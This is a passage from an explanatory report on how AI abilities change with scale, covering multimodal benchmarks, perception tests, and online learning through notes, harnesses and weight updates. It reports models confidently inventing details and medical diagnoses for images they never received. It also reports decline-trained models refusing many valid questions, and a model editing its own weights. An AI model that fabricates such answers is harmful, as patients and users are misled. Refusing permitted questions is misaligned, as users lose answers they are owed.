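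Larger models seem to make choices over time that are more like people's and less consistent. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a delay matters more to them when it is close. For example, someone might divide the value of a payment by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in months. Offered $1,000 now or $1,100 in a month, this person takes the $1,000, because the later payment is worth only $917 to them. If both payments are moved a year later, they are worth $294 and $306, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one, but will change their mind as the date approaches. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage each month would never switch. Mazeika and colleagues found that hyperbolic curves fit larger models better than smaller ones, and that fixed-percentage curves fit the larger models worse.

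## Multimodal reasoning

The consistency tests used only text, so the model received each question exactly as written. A picture adds another source of error, because a model can misread it and then reason correctly from the misreading. A model can also get the right answer without using the picture. In 2026, researchers found that this happens often enough to cast doubt on many well-known scores.

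### Three kinds of question

Imagine a photograph of the pipes under a kitchen sink, and three questions about them:

1. "How many valves are there?" This tests perception, since the answer is visible and needs no further inference.
2. "Valve A feeds valve B, and valve B feeds only the dishwasher. Does the dishwasher get water if I close A?" This tests reasoning about a text description, and nobody needs the photograph to answer it.
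3. "The dishwasher hose is leaking, but I need the tap to keep working. Which valve should I close?" This needs both. The text determines which pipe to follow, and only the photograph shows where it leads.

A caption such as "white pipes with several valves" would be accurate but useless for the third question, because its writer didn't know which pipe would matter.

Researchers can separate perception from reasoning by presenting the same problem as a picture and as text. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, did this with mazes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on small mazes typed out in text characters but generally struggled when it received mazes as images. The route is equally hard to plan in both versions, so most of the difference probably comes from perception. (Typing out a maze also helps by giving every wall an exact position.)

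### How an image enters a model

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design for language models that take images. A separate network called a vision encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a learned projection converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. If the patches are 14 pixels wide, an image of 448 by 448 pixels is divided into 1,024 patches. The language model processes the converted patches like extra tokens placed before the question. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so it has had much more training on words than on pictures.

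The alternative is to train one network on images and text together from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor et al., 2025) compared versions of this approach, using 457 models trained from scratch. Models with a separate image encoder had no inherent advantage over models that passed both kinds of input through the same layers, and the shared design did better at small sizes.

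Training on both kinds of data raises the question of whether one helps the other. Aghajanyan and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), with over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including images, speech and computer code. For two kinds of data, their law has this form:

L(both) = (L1 + L2)/2 − H + A/N^a + B/D^b

L1 and L2 are the losses the model would reach on each kind of data alone, and H is the most that mixing them can lower the average loss. The last two terms represent competition between them, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the amount of data D grow. Mixing the same two kinds of data can therefore hurt a small model but help a large one. For example, if H is 0.10 and competition adds 0.30 in a small model, mixing raises the average loss by 0.20. If competition adds only 0.04 in a large model, mixing lowers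 the average loss by 0.06. In a test, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text clearly outperformed the corresponding models trained on speech or text alone.

Shukor and colleagues also found that models improved significantly when they could learn separate weights for images and text, which is what we would expect if the two compete for space. But both studies predict only loss, not whether a model can follow a pipe.

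### MMMU and its successor

The best-known test of multimodal reasoning is MMMU, which has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an MMMU score of 92.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and an earlier finding that a model could get 42.9% without seeing the images.

The MMMU-Pro benchmark excludes questions that text-only models could answer. Gemini 3 Pro has scored 81.0% on it. For Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, an NVIDIA model page lists developer-reported scores of 81.6% without tools and 83.4% with them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes MMMU-Pro as close to saturation, with little difference left between leading models.

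### Right answers without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. One question was about the number on a licence plate, and others called for a diagnosis from a scan. A model should reply that it can't see an image, but all the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details, on average more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number and, in answer to another question, said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about missing microscope slides, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

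The researchers call this a mirage, to distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it received. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent, and most models then produced them 90–100% of the time. The companies' consumer apps detected missing images more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

This could be dangerous in medicine. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, so these rates don't apply to every failed upload.

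Mirages also affect benchmark scores. Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score as:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

If a model gets 60% right without the images and 75% with them, the images add 15 points and its mirage score is 60/75, or 80%. Across six benchmarks, four leading models had average mirage scores of 70–80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end.

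A model with a mirage score of 80% may have used the image in more than 20% of its correct answers, since it may use the image even where the text would have been enough. Guessing raises the score. On questions with four options, a model that can only guess without the image gets 25% right, so if it gets 75% right with the image, its mirage score is 33%.

This makes earlier trend lines hard to interpret, because most of them record only accuracy with the image. Suppose an older model scored 55% with images and 45% without, and a newer one scores 75% and 60%. The trend line rises by 20 points, but the part that depends on images grows by only 5, from 10 points to 15. A forecast of visual ability that extends this line will be far too high.

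The error can also go the other way. Asadi and colleagues published enough detail to work out both scores for three models on MMMU-Pro:

| Model | With image | Without image | Points added by image | Mirage score | With image, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 73% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 63% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 55% | 72.8% |

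From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the score with images rose by 13 points, but the images' contribution rose by 18. The trend line therefore understates visual progress here, unless Gemini 3 Pro just declined to answer more often when the image was missing.

### What the models used instead

To find questions that can be answered from the text alone, benchmark designers usually tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they did this than when they left the image out without telling it. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it has the image picks up hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. This explanation is untested, but the result shows that the usual check misses some questions that models can answer from text.

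Some of those patterns come from the benchmarks. The team fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, the model beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray, although the result doesn't show that the leading models used the same clues in the text, because they had no such training.

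The last column of the table comes from a cleaned version of MMMU-Pro. The team removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of 1,730. Lucky guesses account for much of this loss. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. So removing 75% of the questions doesn't mean that 75% could be answered from the text alone.

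The cleaned results are also good evidence that models use images. Each model had failed all 428 questions without the picture, but got 67–73% right with it. On MicroVQA, a five-option multiple-choice test about microscope images, the same models scored 62–69% on the full test but only 15–23% on the cleaned version, about what guessing would give. A model can therefore read college diagrams fairly well but get almost no useful information from microscope images.

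### Detecting mirages and training them away

One remedy is to check each answer before the user sees it. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) uses a separate vision model to measure how well the image matches the question. Across 14 models, 57.3% to 75.0% of the test answers were mirages, and the check reduced this to 7.5%. It classified images as related, unrelated, or blank or noisy with 83.5% accuracy.

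Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of mirages inside two open models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one without the image, then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. On radiology questions, a classifier given one answer at a time was right 72–75% of the time. One that compared a mirage-like answer with a matched normal one reached 96–97%, but a monitor in real use wouldn't have that second answer. The label is also imperfect, since a model might guess correctly without the image and then use the evidence in the image to reach the same answer.

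The signal was strongest where the questions gave few clues to the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from the wording, which better-written questions should prevent. In the second, it forms something like a false image internally, so rewriting the questions won't help. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by changing the models' internal activity.

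Ordinary training does little to teach a model to use an image when the question already suggests the answer. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" for 90% of images. A model that ignores the image and assigns "yes" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33, while a model that reads every image perfectly has a loss of zero. If "yes" is right for 99% of images, a model can ignore the image and still reach a loss of 0.06. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the extra loss from ignoring the image equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Standard training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn to decline to answer in those cases.

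Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on each question four times, once each with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same type and an unrelated one. In the last three cases, the correct response was to decline to answer. Mirage rates on invalid images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same type, such as another patient's X-ray.

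The improvement came from including wrong and blank images in the training data. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images alone raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, and adding general examples of refusal still left it at 77.3%. However, models trained with the wrong and blank images also declined more questions about valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 3.5–25.0% of these questions, depending on the random seed. One version of InternVL3-8B almost stopped producing mirages but declined 44.3% of them.

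### Simple pictures that strong models misread

Tests of pure perception avoid most of these problems because their wording gives very few clues to the answer. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) introduced seven tasks with lines, circles and other simple shapes. In one, the model must say whether two bent lines cross zero, one or two times. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, got between about 41% and 76% right. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes other tasks from the set, in which the model must identify the letter circled in red or follow a coloured route on a subway map.

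Stronger models have still done badly on newer, harder tests. BabyVision, by Chen and colleagues, has 388 questions based on tasks for young children, such as finding a matching shape or tracing a line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On a 20-question version, Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind six-year-olds, though all the children came from one school.

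Chen and colleagues blame the models' habit of describing shapes in words. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro compared puzzle pieces by describing their "shoulders" and "necks", and missed the exact outline. In another, it traced a line by describing its path, and switched to a different line at a crossing. This explanation fits the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

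Zhang and colleagues designed 17 tasks using pictures that no short description can capture. In one, the solver counts the loops in a pile of tangled rope. People have to keep looking back at the picture to solve these tasks. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions, while GPT-5.5 got nine right (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 got three (3.5%). The test is scored by exact match, which could hide gradual improvement, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic.

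The most recent results come from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 questions. GPT-6 Astra did best, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts. It scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart, but no model exceeded 27.5% on counting. These figures exaggerate the gap between models and people, because Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people all answered it correctly, and then removed questions that had become too easy for models.

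### Video generators as reasoners

If putting shapes into words is the problem, a model that answers in pictures might do better. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's Veo video generators a picture of a maze and asked for a video of a red circle moving to the exit. Veo 3, which wasn't trained specifically on mazes, found a valid route within ten attempts for 78% of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier.

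Allowing ten attempts is generous, because someone has to pick out the successful video. A language model also rewrites each prompt before Veo generates the video, and the researchers suspect that this model solved some tasks, such as a Sudoku. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. On a task about completing symmetrical patterns, the best-worded prompt beat the worst by 40 to 64 points.

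Image generators have done worse. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 BabyVision questions so that a model could answer by drawing on the picture. Nano Banana Pro did best of the three models tested, getting 18.3% right, and none of them solved any mazes. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) proposes a broader test for video models, with five types of maze, including three-dimensional ones and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Mazes are convenient because a program can check every step, but they cover a small part of visual reasoning.

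Video models are also relevant to LeCun's claim that text gives models too little experience of the physical world. Veo 3 can generate videos in which objects plausibly float, burn or fall with air resistance, and it can show which objects fit into a backpack. But Wiedemer and colleagues present these results as demonstrations. They made 12 attempts per task and judged success themselves. A video model could also reproduce the look of a falling leaf without being able to predict a fall unlike those in its training data.

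A convincing physics score for Veo wouldn't show that video teaches facts that text can't. To test this, researchers would need to train two models on the same text, add video to the training of only one, and ask both the same written questions about physical events. If the model also trained on video did better only on events that people rarely describe, that would support LeCun's argument.

### Which part has moved with scale

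Performance on questions that depend mostly on knowledge and reasoning has risen quickly, and MMMU-Pro has little room left. On the simplest visual tasks, model size alone has helped much less. Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL on BabyVision:

| Parameters | BabyVision score |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.6% |
| 8 billion | 13.1% |
| 32 billion | 17.4% |
| 235 billion | 22.2% |

Between the smallest and largest model, the score rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its launch page (Kimi, 2026), so extending this trend would give it a score of about 27%. Its developer reports 85.7%. Although this score is self-reported and comes from a different model family, and the model could run Python code, for instance to measure or enlarge parts of an image, the gap shows that a forecast from size alone can be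 badly wrong.

Letting models reason longer before answering has also helped little on these tasks. It raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's score from 19.5% to 22.2%, and it barely narrowed the gap between GPT-5.5 and people on the test by Zhang and colleagues. Tools helped more on that test. Coding agents that wrote their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, though they often failed to detect when a program had analyzed the image incorrectly.

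Perception improves between generations. On the same HumanSightBench questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% on counting, compared with 10.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On recognising objects, actions and colours, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from scale.

In at least one model family, larger models were less likely to answer without an image. Ahmed and colleagues found mirage rates of 45.0%, 38.6% and 28.1% for Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. But Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

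For questions that need both image and text, such as which valve to close, perception is therefore usually weaker than reasoning. If a model traces the pipes correctly 60% of the time and reasons correctly in 95% of those cases, it will choose the right valve for the right reasons 57% of the time. Raising its reasoning to 99% would add only about 2 points, but raising its perception to 80% would add 19.

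## Online learning

Online learning is the ability to improve from one attempt to the next. The benchmarks for common sense, consistency and vision don't measure it, because they test how well a model does on one occasion. A plumber who closes the wrong valve will probably remember it at the next visit, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can keep making the same mistake. In July 2026, three leading models played the same board game up to 30 times without improving. By October, newer models were improving with practice, even though their weights stayed fixed between games.

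### Where a model can keep a lesson

Suppose an AI model working as an office assistant is told on Monday that a client wants invoices in euros. It could get Friday's invoice right because Monday's conversation is still in its context window, because the harness saved a note, or because a training step changed the model's weights.

In-context learning doesn't count as online learning because the improvement is lost when a new conversation starts. Improvement that comes from saved notes carries over to new conversations but is lost if the notes are deleted. A change in the weights survives both, but the model has improved only if it also keeps its old skills.

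Scale helps with learning in context. Larger GPT-3 models gained more from each example in the prompt. Scale alone can't make a model learn by saving notes or updating its weights, because a bare model has nowhere to save a file and its weights don't change unless someone updates them. But a larger model might write more useful notes, or lose fewer old skills when its weights change.

### Thirty games without improvement

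Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models probably haven't memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision shouldn't hold them back. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days, which take a person two to four hours and offer 21 objectives. Models get the rules and a card database, and Epoch encourages them to take notes. They know that only the last few plays count, so they can experiment in the earlier ones.

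Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 plays. They achieved far fewer than the 20 objectives that one experienced player achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

They should have learned to manage fatigue through practice. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Dealing with dangerous animals and obstacles first gives the player more turns to pursue objectives.

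| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each game, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another.

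Poor notes were only part of the problem. When the models received a guide with an experienced player's advice, they gained just 2 to 3.5 objectives, so having the right advice in the context window was evidently not enough to make them play well. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

### What practice adds

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a learning score that compares a model's results with and without practice, since a model that does well after ten games may have been just as good at the start. The model plays ten games in one run, and its result is the better of the last two. In a separate run, it plays only two games and is told that it has to score well immediately. The learning score is the ten-game result minus the two-game result. A model that reaches 11 objectives after practice and 8 without it has a learning score of 3.

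When an outside auditor examined the benchmark in July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained between 2 and 3. Epoch AI attributes the gains to better notes. The harness already let models save notes in July, so most of the improvement probably comes from the newer models. It is unclear whether their size or their training caused it.

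Epoch AI also recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out, to play up to ten games each through a text interface similar to the models'. People can't forget what they have learned and start again, so their learning score compares their last two games with their first two. This may exaggerate their learning, because they knew the early games didn't count. Epoch read the game records and found nobody who had treated the early games as throwaways. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have averaged above the median person, and they occasionally match the best person. The median is a rough guide because it comes from only 13 people, recruited through the creators' own networks.

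In its first results, Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the staff page of one of the benchmark's creators. It did so with a single card that let it avoid much of the difficulty of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned the card in September, arguing that the benchmark should measure more than whether a model can find one trick.

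Epoch banned the card after Astra had won with it, which looks like changing the criterion after the fact, but it also applied the ban to Astra's rivals and checked that several of them scored about the same without the card. The people played before the ban, so their results and Astra's published score come from slightly different games. If Astra worked out the card's value through practice, the ban also removed a real case of the learning that the benchmark was meant to detect. Astra may instead have recognised the value as soon as it read the card. Two-game runs with the card allowed would help to distinguish these explanations.

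### The complaint about elicitation

The auditor, Generality Labs, praised the game but complained that the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". A model can't keep ten games in its context window. When the window gets too full, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Only these summaries and the model's notes carry lessons forward. The auditor found that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. It recommended that the harness warn models before each compaction and make them reorganise their notes regularly.

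Epoch AI declined both suggestions because it wants to know whether models can organise their own notes with little help, which is a reasonable thing to measure. It accepts that the results probably understate what models could learn with better support. It also tried 18 games per run, but the extra practice had little effect.

Harness settings can affect scores as much as practice does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens than when it happened near the limit of the context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences amount to 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about as much as most frontier models had gained from practice by October. A forecast of learning scores should therefore specify when compaction happens.

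### Learning a new game from scratch

ARC-AGI-3 tests quicker learning with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. The previous record was 7.8%, held by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder.

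GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Each score is Astra's best with that harness at any reasoning setting.

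With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among people who completed it, out of about 500 testers from the general public. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of how much experience a player needs, but it doesn't measure how much the player reasons between actions.

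ARC Prize acknowledges that, before launching the benchmark, it expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, since a model might solve a game but need much more exploration than a person. Brute-force methods still need that extra exploration, but frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. This is another case in which forecasters expected a gap to last and it soon closed.

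The result is strong evidence of learning within a game but weaker evidence of online learning, because a model can do well without remembering anything from one game to the next. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas an office assistant may have to deal with a client who changes their mind.

### The model's memory or the harness's

Astra's weights were the same under both harnesses, so the difference in its scores came from what each harness preserved. At the low reasoning setting, changing the harness raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The model mostly needed access to its earlier reasoning, so the Standard result alone could make it look bad at learning new games.

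A harness that provides memory doesn't guarantee a good score, though. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two systems from May 2026 that could save information and run code while playing the benchmark's public games. An adapted version of the agent software OpenClaw scored 5.2%. DreamTeam, in which six agents with different roles share files and build a working model of the game, scored 38.1%. Differences between the underlying models may explain some of the gap.

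It is hard to attribute the memory to the model or the harness alone. EBR-bench kept note-taking much the same across models, and newer models learned more. ARC-AGI-3 tested Astra with different harnesses, and its score rose sharply when the harness changed. The harness stores the notes, but the model has to select what to write and when to read it.

Some of Astra's notes were programs it could run. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then others for combat and for predicting guards' movements, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of model and tools, because the people it tested had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

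Separating the two matters for a forecast of what scale will bring, because a better harness can raise scores overnight without a larger model.

### A smooth curve over 134 tasks

*EdgeBench* (2026), by Seed, a research team at the Chinese company ByteDance, tests agents on long jobs instead of repeated games. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, scientific analysis and formal proofs, and human experts needed an average of 57.2 hours for each. An agent can test its work, submit it to a hidden judge, and use the feedback to revise it. Five models attempted every task three times, with 12 hours for each attempt.

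Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, Smax is the highest score that the curve approaches, tmid is the time it takes to reach half of Smax, and β sets the steepness. For example, if Smax is 60, tmid is one hour and β is 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53 after eight, so each doubling of time adds less than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 actually averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight.

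The researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each worth part of the score. Those already achieved make others easier, as a working data loader makes it possible to test an analysis. If x is the share of Smax achieved so far, progress is proportional both to x, which provides help, and to 1 − x, which is what remains:

dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

The equation uses the logarithm of time because the researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required. Its solution is the log-sigmoid curve. The equation also requires the achievements to be fairly evenly connected, so it may not fit a task with one severe bottleneck.

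The log-sigmoid fits very closely, with an average R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect). Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. These results are much weaker evidence for the explanation of why the log-sigmoid should be right, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid.

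The 134-task average also doesn't show how scores changed on individual tasks. Some attempts improved steadily, while others stalled for hours and then jumped. If 100 tasks each went from zero to full marks in one jump, at times spread over two days, their average would still rise smoothly. In an attempt to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, of which only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, with the largest jump between the fourth and fifth hours.

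Because the curve records the best score so far, it can't fall, and it can rise by luck as an agent makes more attempts. To check for this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous attempt or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous attempt averaged 43.0 and the best of the six averaged 36.1, so experience added about 7 points beyond what repeated tries would give.

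*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed, measured as the improvement over two hours, doubled about every three months across leading models released from September 2025. To separate learning from existing knowledge, it used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same. This doesn't fully separate the two, because a model that is better at programming might submit an equally crude first version and then improve it faster without learning more from the feedback.

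Each model has its own fitted curve, with time on the horizontal axis, so none of this is a scaling law in model size. To forecast a new model's progress this way, someone first has to run it for several hours.

### Changing the weights without losing old skills

A model whose weights change during use risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what it learned before. This can happen even when the model has the capacity to learn both the old and new material. For example, a model might have two weights, w1 and w2, which both equal 1. It answers an old question with w1 + w2, and the right answer is 2. It answers a new question with w1, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new question alone raises w1 to 3 and leaves w2 at 1, so the answer to the old question becomes 4. Both answers would be correct if w1 were 3 and w2 were −1, but training on the new question doesn't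 change w2 because the new answer doesn't depend on it.

Adding more weights to this model would create more ways of answering both questions, but training on the new one alone still wouldn't steer the model towards them, whereas training on old and new questions together would. With a large language model, however, someone has to choose which of its many old skills to include in the training, and pay for the computation.

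*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a method from MIT in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. The researchers fine-tune the model on this list, then ask it questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar lists in future.

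They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Training material for one passage | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own untrained list | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the way the material presents the facts matters a great deal. When the model was trained on 200 passages together, SEAL's score fell to 43.8% but remained higher than the alternatives' scores.

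SEAL's best-known result is on visual puzzles. A model with 1 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles from examples in its prompt, but after SEAL training, 72.5% of its updates led to a correct answer. The test had only eight puzzles, with five updates each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best possible update. The 72.5% is the share of updates that succeeded, so an opinion piece in Mint was inaccurate in describing the result as solving over 70% of the puzzles.

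When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. The training had not rewarded the model for keeping old knowledge. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that can reject or shrink updates that would cause too much forgetting. SEAL also takes a lot of compute, since testing a single update took 30 to 45 seconds, and its training needs a set of questions for every passage.

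The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights directly and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 6.6 points. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and nobody had independently repeated the experiment when the article appeared. The result is at most evidence that larger models are better at making a single useful change to their own weights.

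### Sutton and Javed's case

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the field has made a basic mistake by separating training from use. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says people should not need the phrase "continual learning", because ordinary learning never stops.

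Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it. An agent can therefore understand the world only approximately, and has to keep updating its understanding for the situation it is in. Larger models still need to do this, because no amount of collected text will include what a client decides next Tuesday. Sutton made a related argument with the researcher David Silver. Scale AI's *Pioneering the Era of Experience* summarises it as the claim that AI is nearing the limits of what it can learn from fixed human data.

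Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps giving new random weights to a small share of a network's least useful units. The algorithm mainly addresses a different problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. A network that keeps this ability could still overwrite old skills. He may be right, but a convincing test would be a large language model that learns from months of use and still does as well as before on its original tasks.

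The big world hypothesis is a good reason to think that an agent needs to keep learning, but it doesn't establish that what the agent learns has to be stored in its weights. An agent can also update by keeping notes, such as a note about next Tuesday's decision.

### Whether long contexts and notes are enough

For facts such as a client's preference for euros, notes have a clear advantage over retraining. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that their model could understand fully in its prompt, yet after SEAL's update it still got more than half of the questions wrong when the passages weren't in the prompt. Saving each passage and showing it to the model again would probably have worked better. The reversal curse is another reason to prefer notes, because models can easily reverse a fact in their prompt but often can't reverse one they learned in training.

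Notes can also improve performance on longer tasks. Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes agents that ran a simulated amusement park seven times. Between runs, the harness kept strategies that had worked and discarded those that hadn't. The agents' reward rose from 12,121 to 483,019 with no change to the weights. Cognizant sells such systems and reports a single series of runs, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation.

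In another experiment, MIT researchers left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours without a goal. UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration* reports that the agents generally did better on later tasks there than identical models without the experience. Six had discovered that a block goes farther if they release it while jumping. The study had not been peer reviewed.

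Longer context windows help too. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours, when its window was a million tokens rather than 200,000. The model could save files in both cases, so notes did not fully make up for the shorter window.

Still, even a million tokens is small compared with the experience of a job. Models in EBR-bench go through several compactions in a single game. With 250,000 tokens per compaction, ten games would take more than 5 million tokens, and a year of office work would take far more. When the experience no longer fits in the context window, the model depends on summaries, and the auditor found that models managed their notes badly.

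Notes also seem to suit facts better than skills. Reading a guide to cycling doesn't enable someone to ride, and the first strategy guide for EBR-bench helped the July models only modestly. If practical skills are hard to write down, Sutton and Javed are right that some learning has to change the weights. But the October models learned more from their own notes, so part of the difficulty was a limitation of the earlier models.

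Developers may prefer notes even if they solve catastrophic forgetting. As Mint points out, safety tests before release describe the model only as it was when it was tested, and a model that keeps changing its weights may later behave quite differently. Notes can also change a model's behaviour, but a developer can read them and delete the ones that cause trouble.

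## Which abilities matter economically

A company that uses an AI model to prepare invoices needs them to be correct, so better vision is valuable to it only if the model has been misreading receipts. The same improvement might be worth a great deal to a design studio. Researchers seldom choose benchmark tasks with buyers in mind, so a score can rise steeply with little economic effect.

### Difficulty for people and value to a buyer

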